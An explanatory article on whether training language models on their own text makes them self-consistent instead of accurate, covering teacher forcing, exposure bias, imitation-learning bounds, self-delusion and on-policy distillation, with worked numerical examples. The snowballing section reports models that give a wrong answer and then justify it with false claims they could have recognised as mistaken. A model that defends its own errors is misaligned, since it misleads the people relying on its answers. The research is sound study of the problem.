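# Does training language models on their own outputs make them self-consistent rather than accurate?

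## How models learn from other people's text and from their own

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far, which is called the prefix. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which their example model assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then assigns 77% to "the". Today's chatbots produce almost all their text by repeating this step.

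A few sentences into an answer, the model has written much of the prefix itself, whereas in ordinary training the prefix is written by someone else. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether this difference does harm, and they have developed several ways to train models on their own text.

### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

A short training text might read, "Each of 6 crates holds 14 bottles, and 9 bottles break. 6 × 14 = 84. 84 − 9 = 75." If each number is one token, a half-trained model given the text up to "6 × 14 =" might assign 70% probability to 84 and 30% to 74, a carrying error.

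The usual way to train on this text is teacher forcing, in which every prefix comes from the reference text, regardless of what the model would have written. The training program adjusts the model to make the reference token, 84, slightly more probable. At the next number, the prefix ends in "6 × 14 = 84. 84 − 9 =" and the target is 75, even though the model would have written 74 instead of 84 three times in ten.

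Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the objective as a sum of logarithms, one for each token of the reference answer. Each is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the token after the problem and all earlier reference tokens, and training tries to make the sum as large as possible. If the model gives 84 a probability of 0.7 and 75 a probability of 0.9, the two contribute ln 0.7 + ln 0.9 = −0.46. That is the logarithm of 0.63, the chance that the model would get both numbers right when writing on its own (counting the tokens in between as certain). A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore also write perfectly, so any trouble comes from imperfect probabilities.

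In free-running generation, each new token joins the prefix for the next one, even if it is wrong. Three times in ten, the model must therefore continue from a prefix ending in "6 × 14 = 74. 74 − 9 =". Writing 65 would complete the subtraction correctly but give the wrong number of bottles, while writing 75 would give the right number but make the equation false. It would be better to stop and correct the product to 84. The training text contains only the correct version, so it does not directly show how to continue after the error. Other texts in a large collection may well do so, since people make and correct mistakes in writing, but how much a model learns from them is an empirical question. Exposure bias refers both to this mismatch between reference prefixes in training and self-written prefixes in use, and to the harm that people attribute to it.

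Models are trained this way, even though they will later have to work from their own text, mostly because it is fast. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can process all the tokens of a text together. The textbook chapter *Transformers* explains that the program stacks the tokens into one matrix and computes, in a single multiplication, a score for how strongly each position should draw on every other. It then sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which the next step turns into zero. The prediction at the fifth position therefore depends only on the first five tokens, and one pass produces a prediction at every position.

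This works only because all the prefixes exist beforehand. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that conditioning on reference prefixes allows text models to train on all positions after a single pass. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026) gives the same reason for video models, which predict frames instead of tokens. When a model trains on its own output, the 500th token does not exist until the model has generated the 499th. Free-running training on a thousand-token text therefore needs a thousand sequential steps before there is anything to learn from.

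Training a model on its own outputs can make learning harder, as well as requiring more computation. *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on time-series forecasting, notes that errors accumulate over successive predictions when a model trains this way, especially early in training. A model that has barely begun to learn would be continuing its own nonsense. Methods that train on self-written text therefore usually start with a model that is already competent from training with teacher forcing.

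### Three things called self-consistency

The worry that training makes models self-consistent rather than accurate can mean at least three things, and researchers use the same word for all of them.

Prefix consistency means continuing in line with what one has already written, right or wrong. In the crate problem, it means writing 65 after 74. Suppose that two versions of a model each wrongly write 74 in 30% of runs and never err in the subtraction. After the mistake, the older version continues to 65 half the time and the newer version 90% of the time. Otherwise, they go back and correct it. The newer version is more consistent with its prefix but less accurate, at 73% compared with 85%. A model may continue from a mistake even when it has the knowledge to recognize it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built questions on which ChatGPT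 and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When the researchers presented those claims separately, the two models, both now long out of date, identified 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively.

Agreement across samples is how often a model's independent answers to the same question match. Each answer is generated without access to the others, so a model can have prefix consistency without agreement across samples. A model that always continues consistently from its own first step can still answer 75 in seven runs and 65 in three. Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers a harder question ten times. Before a round of training, four answers give the same wrong number, three are right, and three each give a different wrong number. After training, nine give the same wrong number as the original four and one is right. The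 share of samples giving the most common answer has risen from 40% to 90%, while accuracy has fallen from 30% to 10%.

Comparisons between real models also show that a more self-consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers, fifty per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 89%, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini's was right 52% of the time. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the comparison less reliable, but when Ding reran 48 questions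 with a fixed prompt, the difference in agreement was the same and the two models were equally accurate.

Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding examined, models were more often correct on questions with more agreement, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The models date from April 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

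The third sense is confidence on one's own text, meaning how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are as it writes. The standard measure is entropy, which *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) defines for a next-token distribution as H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens. Low entropy means high confidence. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. If the model puts 50% on 84 and 50% on 74, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. At 70% on 84 and 30% on 74, it is 0.88 bits. At 10% on 84 and 90% on 74, it is 0.47 bits, and swapping the two numbers would give the same value because the formula doesn't account for which outcome is right. A model that moves from 70/30 to 10/90 becomes much more confident, while its chance of giving the correct product, 84, drops from 70% to 10%.

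*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the training program scores the model's texts and makes high-scoring ones more probable. Entropy at the key decision points of the reasoning started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong attempts. It fell in both, but faster in the wrong ones, and by the end the model was more confident at those points in wrong attempts than in right ones.

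Agreement and confidence are often correlated, which is one reason people confuse them, but a training program has to compute them differently. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) separates rewards for confidence, computed from the probabilities within one answer, from rewards for agreement among several answers. Both kinds of reward rely on the assumption that what they measure is correlated with correctness.

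Some authors use "self-consistent" more broadly still. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to a model that gives suitably related answers to related questions, for instance the same factual answer whatever opinion the user has voiced. They propose training for this directly, alongside an ordinary objective based on true data or rewards, to rule out trivial solutions such as a model that answers "yes" to every wording of every question. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly measures how uniformly a model applies a concept across related prompts, using 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept. More consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical questions. Within a single model, however, consistency did not predict which concepts were vulnerable, so the finding is better suited to comparing models than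 to explaining what goes wrong inside one.

### Measuring the distance between two models

Entropy describes a single distribution. To train one model on another's predictions, researchers need a measure of how much two distributions differ, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

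Suppose a teacher model assigns 90% probability to 84 and 10% to 74, and a student model assigns 50% to each. With the student as P and the teacher as Q, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits. With the roles exchanged, it is 0.53 bits. The order matters because P supplies the weights in the average. When the student is P, the average is over what the student tends to write, so the training program can estimate it from the student's own text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses this version under its common name, reverse KL.

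A low divergence means that the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's, but both can be wrong. If both give 74 a probability of 90% and match on every other answer, the divergence is zero even if 74 is wrong.

### Where the prefix and the training signal come from

The two choices in training a language model that matter most for this question are whose text forms the prefix and what determines which next tokens the training program makes more probable. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, makes the same distinction, between the source of the states and the source of the signal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, organize their survey of the field mainly by whose text is used. They call training on-policy when the current version of the model generated the text, and off-policy when the text came from elsewhere, including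 from earlier versions of the same model. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adds a third choice, the weight that each example receives, which the table below leaves out.

| Method | Where the prefix comes from | Where the training signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The reference text | The next token of the reference text |
| Scheduled sampling | The reference text, with some of the model's own tokens in place of the original ones | The next token of the reference text |
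| On-policy distillation | The model's own text | A teacher model's next-token probabilities |
| Unselected self-training | The model's own text | The next token of that same text |
| Reward for agreement | The model's own text | The answer that most of the model's own samples give |
| Reward for checked answers | The model's own text | A check outside the model, such as a known answer or a test suite |

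The three methods treat the slip in the crate problem differently. In teacher forcing, 74 never appears in a prefix. Scheduled sampling, introduced in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015), may put 74 there, but the next number to predict is still the 84 of the reference text. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes 74 itself, and a competent teacher gives that token a low probability, so training makes the student less likely to write it. After "74 − 9 =" the same teacher may well favor 65, because it works from the same prefix as the student. Thinking Machines show an example in which the teacher penalized the phrases that led the student to a wrong final answer but not the answer itself, which was predictable from the text before it.

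When a model is trained on its own outputs without any selection, it is trained to produce both 74 and 65, just as it would be if they had appeared in a textbook. Rewarding agreement reinforces the text that ends in 65 whenever most of the model's other attempts also end in 65. If the final answer is checked against the known answer, 75, that text gets no reward, but the check doesn't show which of the two steps was wrong.

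A model trains on prefixes that contain its own mistakes only in the rows below teacher forcing. In two of those rows, unselected self-training and reward for agreement, no information about the right answer comes from outside the model. Actual training pipelines combine several rows, and changing a method can move it from one row to another. For example, discarding the wrong answers before self-training adds an outside check.

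The remaining questions are whether teacher forcing makes models build on their own errors, such as the 74, even when they could have detected them, and whether training on their own text fixes this or makes it worse.

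## What theory says about errors growing with length

Suppose that a model gets each step of an answer right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the answer. An answer of T steps is then right with probability p^T, which is about 37% when p = 0.99 and T = 100. Half of all answers fail at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%.

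In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argues against models that write one token at a time. He says each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, so the chance of staying inside falls exponentially with length. A participant in the forum debate *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* adds that halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can write reliably.

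The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the two assumptions, independence and no recovery. The formula doesn't require independence, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption", but only that p stay the same at every step. As in the crate problem, the chance of a text with no mistakes is the product of the chances of getting each step right on a correct prefix, whether or not the steps are independent. Since p is the accuracy on correct prefixes, which are what teacher forcing provides, the formula would apply equally to a model with no exposure bias.

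A constant per-token error rate p is unrealistic for most text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the many that grammar and context make easy. It hypothesizes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a text of T tokens had log₂ T key tokens, with a 5% error rate on each and no errors on the rest, the chance of an error-free text would fall from 71% at 100 tokens to 51% at 10,000. With a 5% error rate on every token, that chance would be below 1% at 100 tokens.

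The result changes even more if a model can recover from errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing p^T with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and can return to the first from the second. If the chance of going off track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 10% per step, the chance of being on track after 100 steps is 91%, rather than the 37% that p^T gives. Miranda has in mind systems with an outside checker that lets them go back and try again. But a commenter in the forum debate points out that models also revise wrong answers partway through their own reasoning, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

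Some tasks do leave little room for recovery. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with one correct output. They argue that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which each position draws on earlier ones, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. From this they derived a formula relating accuracy to task complexity, with two adjustable parameters: a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. The formula closely fitted the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various tasks, with some deviations.

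### Copying an expert

The p^T argument counts an answer as lost after its first mistake and ignores later ones. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, also count the later mistakes. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver mostly sees the road from the middle of the lane, so if it drifts to the edge, it is in a situation the recordings hardly cover. Training only on situations the expert encounters is called behavior cloning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with prefixes as the situations and next tokens as the actions.

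*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the average probability that the copy acts differently from the expert in situations the expert encounters, and suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The bound is quadratic in T because the copy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can spoil every step after it.

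With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a copy whose mistakes remain isolated makes 0.1 mistakes on average. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the average is about 4.9, and the upper bound, εT², is 10. Arora and colleagues apply the range from εT to εT² to language models. Where real models fall in that range has to be measured.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the length, as long as ε is small. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, and errs with probability ε when the previous one is correct. Running on its own output, it makes T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes on average, or about 4.7 for the same numbers. The formula describes a sequence of two symbols in which each slip inverts everything after it, until another slip inverts it back. The program gets 99.9%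 of its steps right given what it has just written. Nearly all of its wrong outputs follow correctly from an earlier wrong output, as with 65 after 74 in the crate problem.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would take there. The program trains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can also take over some of the steps, so that an incompetent program doesn't fill the collection with situations it will never reach later. At the end, the researchers keep the version that does best on validation data.

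How much this helps depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. A program that disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one version of the program produced by DAgger has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the average loss of the best single program on the situations from all rounds. The proof requires about uT rounds, unlimited samples in each, and a bounded, strongly convex loss that is never smaller than the error rate. Neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition.

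When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. With u = 3, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.3 plus the additive constant. If the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT². In the crate problem, an expert who sees "6 × 14 = 74" can write a short correction, which keeps u small. An expert who can only complete the subtraction or stop can't correct the answer.

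DAgger's ε also depends on how well the program can learn from the labels. The situations it reaches are messier than the expert's, and a small model may be unable to match the expert in all of them. If the cost counts only disagreement with the expert, u is never more than 1, whether or not the final answer is right. If the expert also continues from 74 to 65, copying that counts as a success under the bound.

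### When the model class contains the expert

The εT² bound takes the error of the fit, ε, as given. *Projected Distillation* (2026) notes that the bound shrinks as this error shrinks. It therefore matters how small training makes the error and whether longer texts make it harder to reduce.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answered this for the log loss, the same sum of logarithms that teacher forcing uses. Their main theorem has the following conditions:

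- The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The learner chooses from a finite class of M models, and the expert is one of them.
- The total score for a text lies between 0 and R.
- The training data are n independent texts that the expert produced, and the learner finds the model with the lowest log loss on them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score of the chosen model is then at most 8R ln(2M/δ)/n below the expert's. The length T doesn't appear in this bound. With a million candidate models, 10,000 texts, a maximum score of 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014 for texts of any length.

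The proof compares whole texts instead of single tokens. The log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the text, so minimizing them fits the distribution of complete texts. The copy's text is the same as the expert's until the copy first departs from it. The chance that the copy goes wrong somewhere in its own text therefore equals the chance that it would go wrong somewhere along the expert's text, which is what training measures. The copy doesn't need to perform well on unfamiliar prefixes because it rarely reaches one.

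This is compatible with the p^T formula, because p isn't fixed. Under these conditions, the chance of a first mistake anywhere in the text depends on n and not on T, so the chance of a mistake per token has to fall as the texts get longer. But the theorem assumes that the training texts and the model's own texts have the same length T, so it doesn't cover a model that learned from texts of 1,000 tokens and then writes 10,000.

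One of the conditions is that the score cannot grow with every step. If each token can earn up to one point, for example, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to length. Another condition is that M does not grow with length, which is reasonable for a transformer because it uses the same parameters at every position. With separate parameters for each position, ln M would be proportional to T.

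Human writers are not deterministic either. For experts who choose at random among several continuations, Foster and colleagues prove a bound that still does not depend on T when R is fixed, but in general it shrinks only as 1/√n. If the score can grow with every step, learning may require a number of texts proportional to T² with any method, even one that consults the expert during training.

They prove that no such interactive method beats the log loss for every class of models that contains the expert, though one can still do better in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first step is so complicated that copying it takes an enormous number of demonstrations, but the second step, which can repair a bad first one, is simple. DAgger quickly learns the repair and never needs to master the first step.

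Foster and colleagues also trained copies on tasks of different lengths, giving each copy the same network architecture as the expert. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap to the expert. The gap did widen with length when a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers' explanation is that longer bracket sequences need a more complex network, which makes M grow.

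### When it does not

No real model class contains the exact process that produced internet text, and a small student usually can't match a large teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error then depends on length again. They measure the gap between model and expert by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no texts in common.

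Their bound for the log loss again assumes a finite class and n independent texts from the expert, but the expert may now be outside the class. It also assumes the expert never gives a token more than W times the probability that any model in the class gives it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's distance from the expert is at most a constant times (T ln W)/δ times the best model's distance, plus terms that vanish as n grows. A modified procedure removes the division by δ, but the factor T ln W is unavoidable for the log loss, even with unlimited data.

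An example with just two models proves this. With T = 100 and W = 10, T ln W is about 230. The expert answers most prompts with a hundred a's, but answers one in a thousand, the rare prompts, with a hundred b's. Model A is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it gives each b a probability of only 10%. Model B is perfect on the rare prompts, but on another 23% of prompts it wrongly begins with b one time in five. Model A fails on 0.1% of prompts and model B on 4.6%. Yet the average log loss is 0.23 for A and only 0.05 for B, so training selects B.

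This happens because model A incurs log loss on all hundred tokens of each rare text, while model B incurs it on only one token per text. At 200 tokens, model B fails on 9.2% of prompts in the same construction. Model B errs only in the first token and then writes the remaining a's correctly, so its errors don't accumulate as it writes. The damage grows with length because training selects the wrong model, before that model has written anything.

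Changing the per-token loss doesn't solve the problem. For any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the distance is at least proportional to T times the best possible. The models in that case have separate parameters at each position, and the best one's distance is only 2^(−T), so the result may have little bearing on transformers. Comparing the probabilities of whole texts achieves a constant factor, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also prove that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant or to the logarithm of T, even for a simple class of models. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm could reach, say, the square root of T.

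The extra factor also depends on the measure of distance. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) proves that replacing the Hellinger distance with KL divergence between whole texts makes the factor a constant, although the error due to limited data still grows with T. In the example, model B is closer to the expert by KL divergence, which the log loss minimizes, but model A is still better for a user who wants correct answers.

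Interactive training has a stronger theoretical case when the expert is unreliable. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a proof that, when the expert is corrupted in a known way, the dependence on length can differ exponentially between learning from fixed demonstrations and learning on-policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that on-policy distillation from a noisy expert can keep the growth polynomial in the length T. Eliminating the growth requires a further condition on the noise, and the method that does so needs an amount of data proportional to the number of candidate models.

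### What happens after the first mistake

All these theorems bound either the total cost of a text or the distance between two distributions of texts. They don't describe what a model does after making a mistake. Foster and colleagues' proof for deterministic experts counts the entire score as lost at the first departure from the expert, and the εT² bound allows every later step to be wrong.

Three models could write 74 equally often, be otherwise perfect on correct prefixes, and still behave differently after the mistake. One might continue to 65 and defend it, another might start writing nonsense, and the third might correct the product. All three have the same ε and εT² bound, but only the third gives the right number of bottles. Whether a bound grows with length is therefore no evidence of whether models defend their mistakes or correct them. To find out whether accuracy per step falls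 after a mistake, researchers have to put mistakes into the prefix and see what the model writes next.

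## What theory says about a model treating its own words as evidence

The bounds on copying an expert assume that the model has all the information the expert acts on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) drops that assumption and shows that even a perfect predictor can draw false conclusions from its own output if the people it learned from had information it lacks.

### The prize and the frog

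Their smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many rounds, each giving the box that the expert opened and then what was inside. Half the records read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize". A perfect predictor therefore gives each box a 1/2 probability of being opened and, after either choice, gives the prize a probability of 1 of being inside. These predictions are correct when the expert is the one choosing.

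Now the model plays by itself. It picks a box by sampling from its own predictions, which give each box an equal chance. Suppose it picks box 1. Before anyone looks inside, the model computes P(prize | box 1) = 1, although the true chance is 1/2. It would have been just as certain about box 2. A larger model or more records of the expert wouldn't help, because the predictions already fit the records perfectly.

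Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, meaning that the model takes its own action as evidence about the world. The expert's action is evidence, because the expert opens box 1 with probability 1 when the prize is there and probability 0 when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, once the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there is (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1. The model chooses by coin toss, so its choice gives no information about where the prize is.

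### Observing a choice and making one

A model that treats its own words as evidence makes the mistake of conditioning on its choice of words instead of intervening on it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farm where how long the lawn sprinkler runs depends on the season. Conditioning on the sprinkler running for ten minutes means keeping only the days when that happened, which fall mostly in certain seasons. Intervening means setting the sprinkler to ten minutes every day, whatever the season. A farmer can infer something about the time of year from finding the sprinkler running, but not from switching it on.

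The usual notation for an intervention is do(). In the box example, do(box 1) means opening box 1 in every round, wherever the prize is. This gives P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2, the right answer. The model can still learn from what happens next, since a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

The expert's records don't show which calculation to use, because they could look exactly the same whether or not opening a box somehow determined where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues point out that if it did, conditioning would be correct.

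When a model makes several choices in a row, a false conclusion can also affect the later ones. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model knows these probabilities but not which arm is best. In two of three twenty-pull games, the version that conditioned on its own pulls mostly repeated a wrong arm. The version that intervened was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three games.

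Suppose the model pulls arm 3 once and gets nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to 8%. If the model also treats its own pull as evidence, as though an expert had chosen it, the probability rises to 33% instead. This is because an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best, while a pull is only three times as likely to fail if it isn't. Each further failed pull of arm 3 raises the probability again.

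Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, conclude that the delusion is large when most of the evidence comes from the expert's choices, but that conditioning and intervening give similar results when most of it comes from the environment's responses. With payout rates of 95% and 5%, for instance, the failed pull would lower the probability of arm 3 to 7% even with conditioning.

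They also give an example from driving. Human drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down, even where they can't see it. A self-driving car that learned from them but has no forecast could take its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice. Vuorio and colleagues distinguish this from the accumulation of errors in unfamiliar situations, which can happen even when the learner has all the information the demonstrators had.

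### From boxes to text

When a model generates text, its actions are the tokens it writes, and the hidden information is whatever the human writers knew but didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model answering a question about a research paper. The model has no information about who wrote the paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. It then predicts the next token from text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such statements usually know the author, so the model may treat the guess as a fact and build on it.

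Suppose that ten names are equally plausible to the model, and that people who name an author are right 95% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the other nine names. The model's guess is right 10% of the time. Once the guess is in the prefix, a model that conditions on it as if a person had written it gives that name a 95% probability of being correct. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a forum post, describes the same effect when a model copies a better-informed person. The model guesses the information it lacks, then acts as confidently as if it had observed it.

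This is consistent with the earlier point that a model with perfect next-token probabilities would also write perfectly, in the sense that it would produce each text as often as human writers do. In its texts, as in theirs, the statements that follow a name fit that name. But the human writers chose the name because that person wrote the paper, while the model chose it by chance, so what the model writes about this paper is usually wrong.

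The training objective can therefore reward prefix consistency even without exposure bias. If the model instead treated the name it wrote as an intervention rather than as evidence, it would still guess the wrong name nine times in ten. But it would stay uncertain about the author afterward, so it could hedge, check or withdraw the name instead of adding more claims about Maxwell.

To intervene, a model has to treat its own tokens differently from those written by others. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of a token as one symbol when the model wrote it and another when it didn't. With two possible tokens at each of three positions, this gives 64 possible prefixes instead of 8. Pretraining, the initial round of teacher forcing on a large collection of text, doesn't teach this distinction, because the model's output never affects the text it sees. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds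 that this reason no longer holds once the collection includes text written by AI. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a pretrained model was about as uncertain when reading its own text as when reading other models' text, though later training changes this.

### Playing as if someone else will finish the game

Douglas and colleagues describe a second failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A model chooses its next move as if a typical player from the training data, rather than the model itself, would make the remaining moves. This can happen even when no facts about the world are hidden.

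Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the other cards are. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose cards at random. In one game in eight they choose three diamonds and win, and in one in four they start with a heart and win. So two-thirds of the winning games start with a heart. To turn the predictor into a player, a program inputs a win as the game's outcome and chooses cards in the proportions the predictor gives for winning games. The resulting player starts with a heart, the worse card, two-thirds of the time.

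Yet if this model starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because no other continuation wins. A diamond is therefore a certain win for the model, though it is a bad first card for a random player. The model still wins only two-thirds of its games, even though its predictions about the players in its data are correct. More generally, such a model can avoid plans that need several good moves in a row because most people in its training data would fail to carry them out.

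### Retraining with real outcomes

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining a model on its own actions can remove both failures. To remove incoherence, the model plays games, trains only on those it won, and then plays again. The proof covers games with finite numbers of states, moves and rounds, and a single win-or-lose result at the end. If the initial model gives every move some probability in every state, repeating this cycle brings it ever closer to an optimal strategy.

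In the card game, each cycle doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and then 4:1. The share of games won rises from 67% to 75%, 83% and then 90%.

The researchers also tried this on tic-tac-toe with a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. When it went first against an opponent that played at random, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, which is consistent with the proof, since it only guarantees that incoherence disappears in the limit.

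Their argument about self-delusion is that the choice of box depends on where the prize is in the expert's records, but not in the model's own games. The chosen box therefore holds the prize in half of those games, and a model trained on them and their real outcomes learns the right probability. The training program only needs to place the prize independently of the model's choice, open the chosen box and record what is inside.

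The result depends on that last step. If the model writes the outcome itself, it writes "prize" every time, because that is what it predicts. The new records then match the expert's, so training on them changes nothing. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about web text. When a model's output is added to its later training data, learning from it only confirms the model's delusions.

The table shows what a perfect predictor would learn from each kind of record in the box example. The third row is a variation in which the training program receives the real outcomes but discards the failures.

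| Records used for training | Share with a prize | Share with a frog | Learned probability of a prize after choosing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's choices and their outcomes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The model's choices and their real outcomes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The model's choices and their real outcomes, keeping only the prizes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The model's choices and outcomes it wrote itself | 100% | 0% | 100% |

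Keeping only successes works in the card game, where a winning record shows which cards to play. It restores the delusion in the box example, because a win there shows only that the model was lucky, and without the frogs the model can't learn how often it guesses wrong. Adding the model's games to the expert's records only partly corrects the delusion. With equal numbers of both, and no indication of who made each choice, the learned probability is 75%.

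The two failures also differ in whether fixing them requires an outside check. In the card game, the chance of winning depends only on the visible cards, so a perfect predictor could estimate it from the cards alone and label its own games with the right frequencies. Retraining on those games would still improve its play. In the box example, the outcome depends on a fact that the model has no access to and that its own text cannot supply.

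Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy for self-delusion on a simulated padlock with fifteen switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five changed. The model was first trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so after flipping the last switches, it predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then had the model play, labeled the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it on the results. The KL divergence between its predictions of whether the lock would open and the true probabilities fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

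The success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, although the model had become much better at predicting whether it had opened the lock. That is still an improvement, because predicting a likely failure gives a reason to try again. For a language model, the equivalent of opening the box would be running the program it wrote or looking up the author it named.

The forum post on behavior cloning argues that reinforcement learning encourages the right level of confidence, because a model that is too sure or too unsure of itself earns less reward. This works only if the reward depends on the real outcome. Rewarding agreement among the model's own samples would give it no information about that outcome.

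### Asking someone who knows

Ortega and colleagues propose another remedy, which works much like DAgger. An expert who knows the hidden fact labels each of the model's choices with the correct choice, and the model trains on those labels. The model's own choice stays in the prefix but is never the target. Because that choice has no connection to the hidden fact, the model learns not to treat it as evidence. In the box example, the expert would name each box half the time, whichever one the model had picked.

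DAgger's usual advantage over ordinary copying shrinks as the copy gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert has information hidden from the model, the expert's help remains necessary even with a perfect model and unlimited data. A teacher model that, like the student, treats "Maxwell" in the student's text as evidence can't provide that help.

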